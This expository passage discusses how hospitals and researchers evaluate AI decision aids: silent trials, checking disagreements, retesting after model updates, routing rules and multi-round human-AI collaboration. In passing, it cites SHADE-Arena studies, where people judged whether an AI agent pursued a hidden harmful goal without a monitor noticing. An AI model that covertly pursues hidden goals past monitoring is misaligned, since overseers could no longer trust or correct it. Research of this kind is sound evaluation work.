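Before deploying a model as an aid, a hospital can run a *silent trial*. The model reads every X-ray as it arrives, but its answers go into a file that the doctors can't see. The doctors work as usual, and the hospital later compares both sets of answers with what turned out to be true.

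This fixes several weaknesses of a laboratory baseline, because the doctors have their normal tools, time pressure and motives, and see the normal mix of X-rays. Baselines can vary widely between settings. Shi and colleagues and Xu and colleagues each asked groups of three online workers about transcripts from SHADE-Arena, a test of whether an AI agent can pursue a hidden harmful goal without a monitoring system noticing. The majority was right on 61% in one study and 42% in the other. On factual search questions, it was right on 80% and 69%. The studies used different platforms and instructions, and the scored questions were not identical. Since baselines differed this much between two online studies by overlapping teams, a hospital should be cautious about using another hospital's baseline.

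A silent trial can also expose serious practical problems, such as images that arrive in a format the model can't read or results that take 20 minutes to appear. And it tests whether the confidence cut-off for routing works under local conditions. Konuk and colleagues warn that a cut-off chosen on familiar data may not suit a new hospital or machine.

Finding the right answers is harder in a hospital than in a laboratory. If the doctor sees no fracture, the patient usually goes home without another scan, so the hospital may never learn of a missed fracture that the model could have helped to catch. The hospital therefore needs an independent check of every X-ray on which the doctor and the model disagree. With two possible answers, checking these 170 X-rays is enough to show that the model is right on 50 more than the doctor. The doctor and the model gave the same answer on the other 830,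 so those add equally to both scores.

Finding the shared errors takes a further check. A random sample of 200 of the 830 agreements would contain about 22 shared errors, which puts their share of all X-rays at 9%, give or take 3.6 points. Skipping this check would make both the doctor and the model look more accurate than they are, and would hide the errors that advice is least likely to fix.

There is also an ethical problem, because a reviewer who opens the file in time may see that the model has flagged a fracture in a patient the doctor is about to send home. Warning the doctor protects the patient but turns that case into an assisted one. The hospital needs a rule for this before the study starts, and it should record every warning so that the analysis can account for them.

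A silent trial can't measure $k$ or $s$. It can't show whether doctors will copy the model's mistakes, ignore its good advice, take longer over each X-ray or order more scans. Its results estimate how well routing would work, but they are only a starting point for estimating the effect of advice. The next step is to show the advice to a randomly chosen group of doctors while the others continue without it, and to check both groups' answers in the same way. The hospital should count separately how often each group is right when the model is wrong, because average accuracy may barely change even if doctors stop catching the model's mistakes.

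### Testing again after an update

Such results apply to one version of the model. Bansal and colleagues found in 2019 that an update can make a model more accurate but make the person and model together less accurate. A simple check for this risk is to measure what share of the cases the old version got right the new one also gets right. In the earlier X-ray example, the updated model got 835 of those 850 cases right, or 98%, but the doctor still became less accurate because the few new mistakes were on X-rays where the doctor had learned to defer to the model. A high share is reassuring, but someone still has to look at where the new errors are.

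More recent results show how much the four-cell table itself can change when the model does. Shi and colleagues compared three models with the same unaided answers to 240 factual search questions, on which people were right 80.4% of the time:

| Model | Model's accuracy | Only the model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 7.9% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.2% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 89.2% | 4% |

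Qwen is a small model and may have lacked web search, so this change is more drastic than most updates. But giving a model a search tool is a common update, and here the same people could go from being essential to adding almost nothing.

Models with similar overall accuracy can also need different supervision. On robot tasks with clearly specified objects and actions, people rightly refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet rightly refused two that people accepted. For Gemini, the numbers were 20 and eight. Under a policy of refusing whenever either the person or the model refuses, people's judgement would play a very different role with each model, although the models' accuracy over the whole study differed by only two points.

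Written rules about which tasks suit people and which suit an AI can also fail in a new setting. Shi and colleagues turned the patterns from the study by Xu and colleagues into instructions for a language model, which used them to route each question to a person or an AI from the question alone. Simple look-ups and social manipulation, for instance, were meant to go to people, and technical reasoning to the AI. This router did about as well as always using the AI, and significantly worse on cultural questions. Both the AI and the tasks had changed since the rules were written, so the experiment can't show which change made the rules fail. A hospital that updates its software and starts using it on a new group of patients would face the same uncertainty.

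Retesting can take less work than the original test because the hospital can reuse the doctors' unaided answers. If the model's new errors are on the same kinds of X-ray as before, a small assisted check may be enough. If they are on different kinds, the old assisted readings no longer show what doctors will do, and the hospital needs new ones.

Doctors' unaided judgement can also change after deployment. After a year with the model, they may read X-rays as it would even when working without it, or may have lost some practice at reading them alone. The stored baseline would then be out of date. Asking a few doctors to keep reading some X-rays without the model would show whether this is happening, though the hospital would have to accept any extra errors they made.

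An alternative to occasional retests is to correct the system continually. *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) considers a person and an AI exchanging lists of possible answers over several rounds. The user limits how often the AI's list may leave out a right answer that the person already had, an error the paper calls *counterfactual harm*. A second limit applies to how often the list may fail to supply a right answer that the person had missed.

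If the AI gave its list only once, at the end, past cases would be enough to set these limits in advance. But when the list influences what the person proposes next, past cases show how people reacted to different advice. Noorani and colleagues therefore adjust the AI's lists after every case, and they prove that this keeps both kinds of failure near the chosen rates without assuming anything about how people behave. The method worked in simulated medical diagnosis and in an online experiment with picture puzzles.

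The guarantee covers only what the AI's list contains, so a person can still reject a right answer that the list kept. The guarantee also requires knowing the right answer after each case. With a puzzle, that answer is available immediately, but the hospital may wait weeks for a second scan, and most patients who go home never get one.
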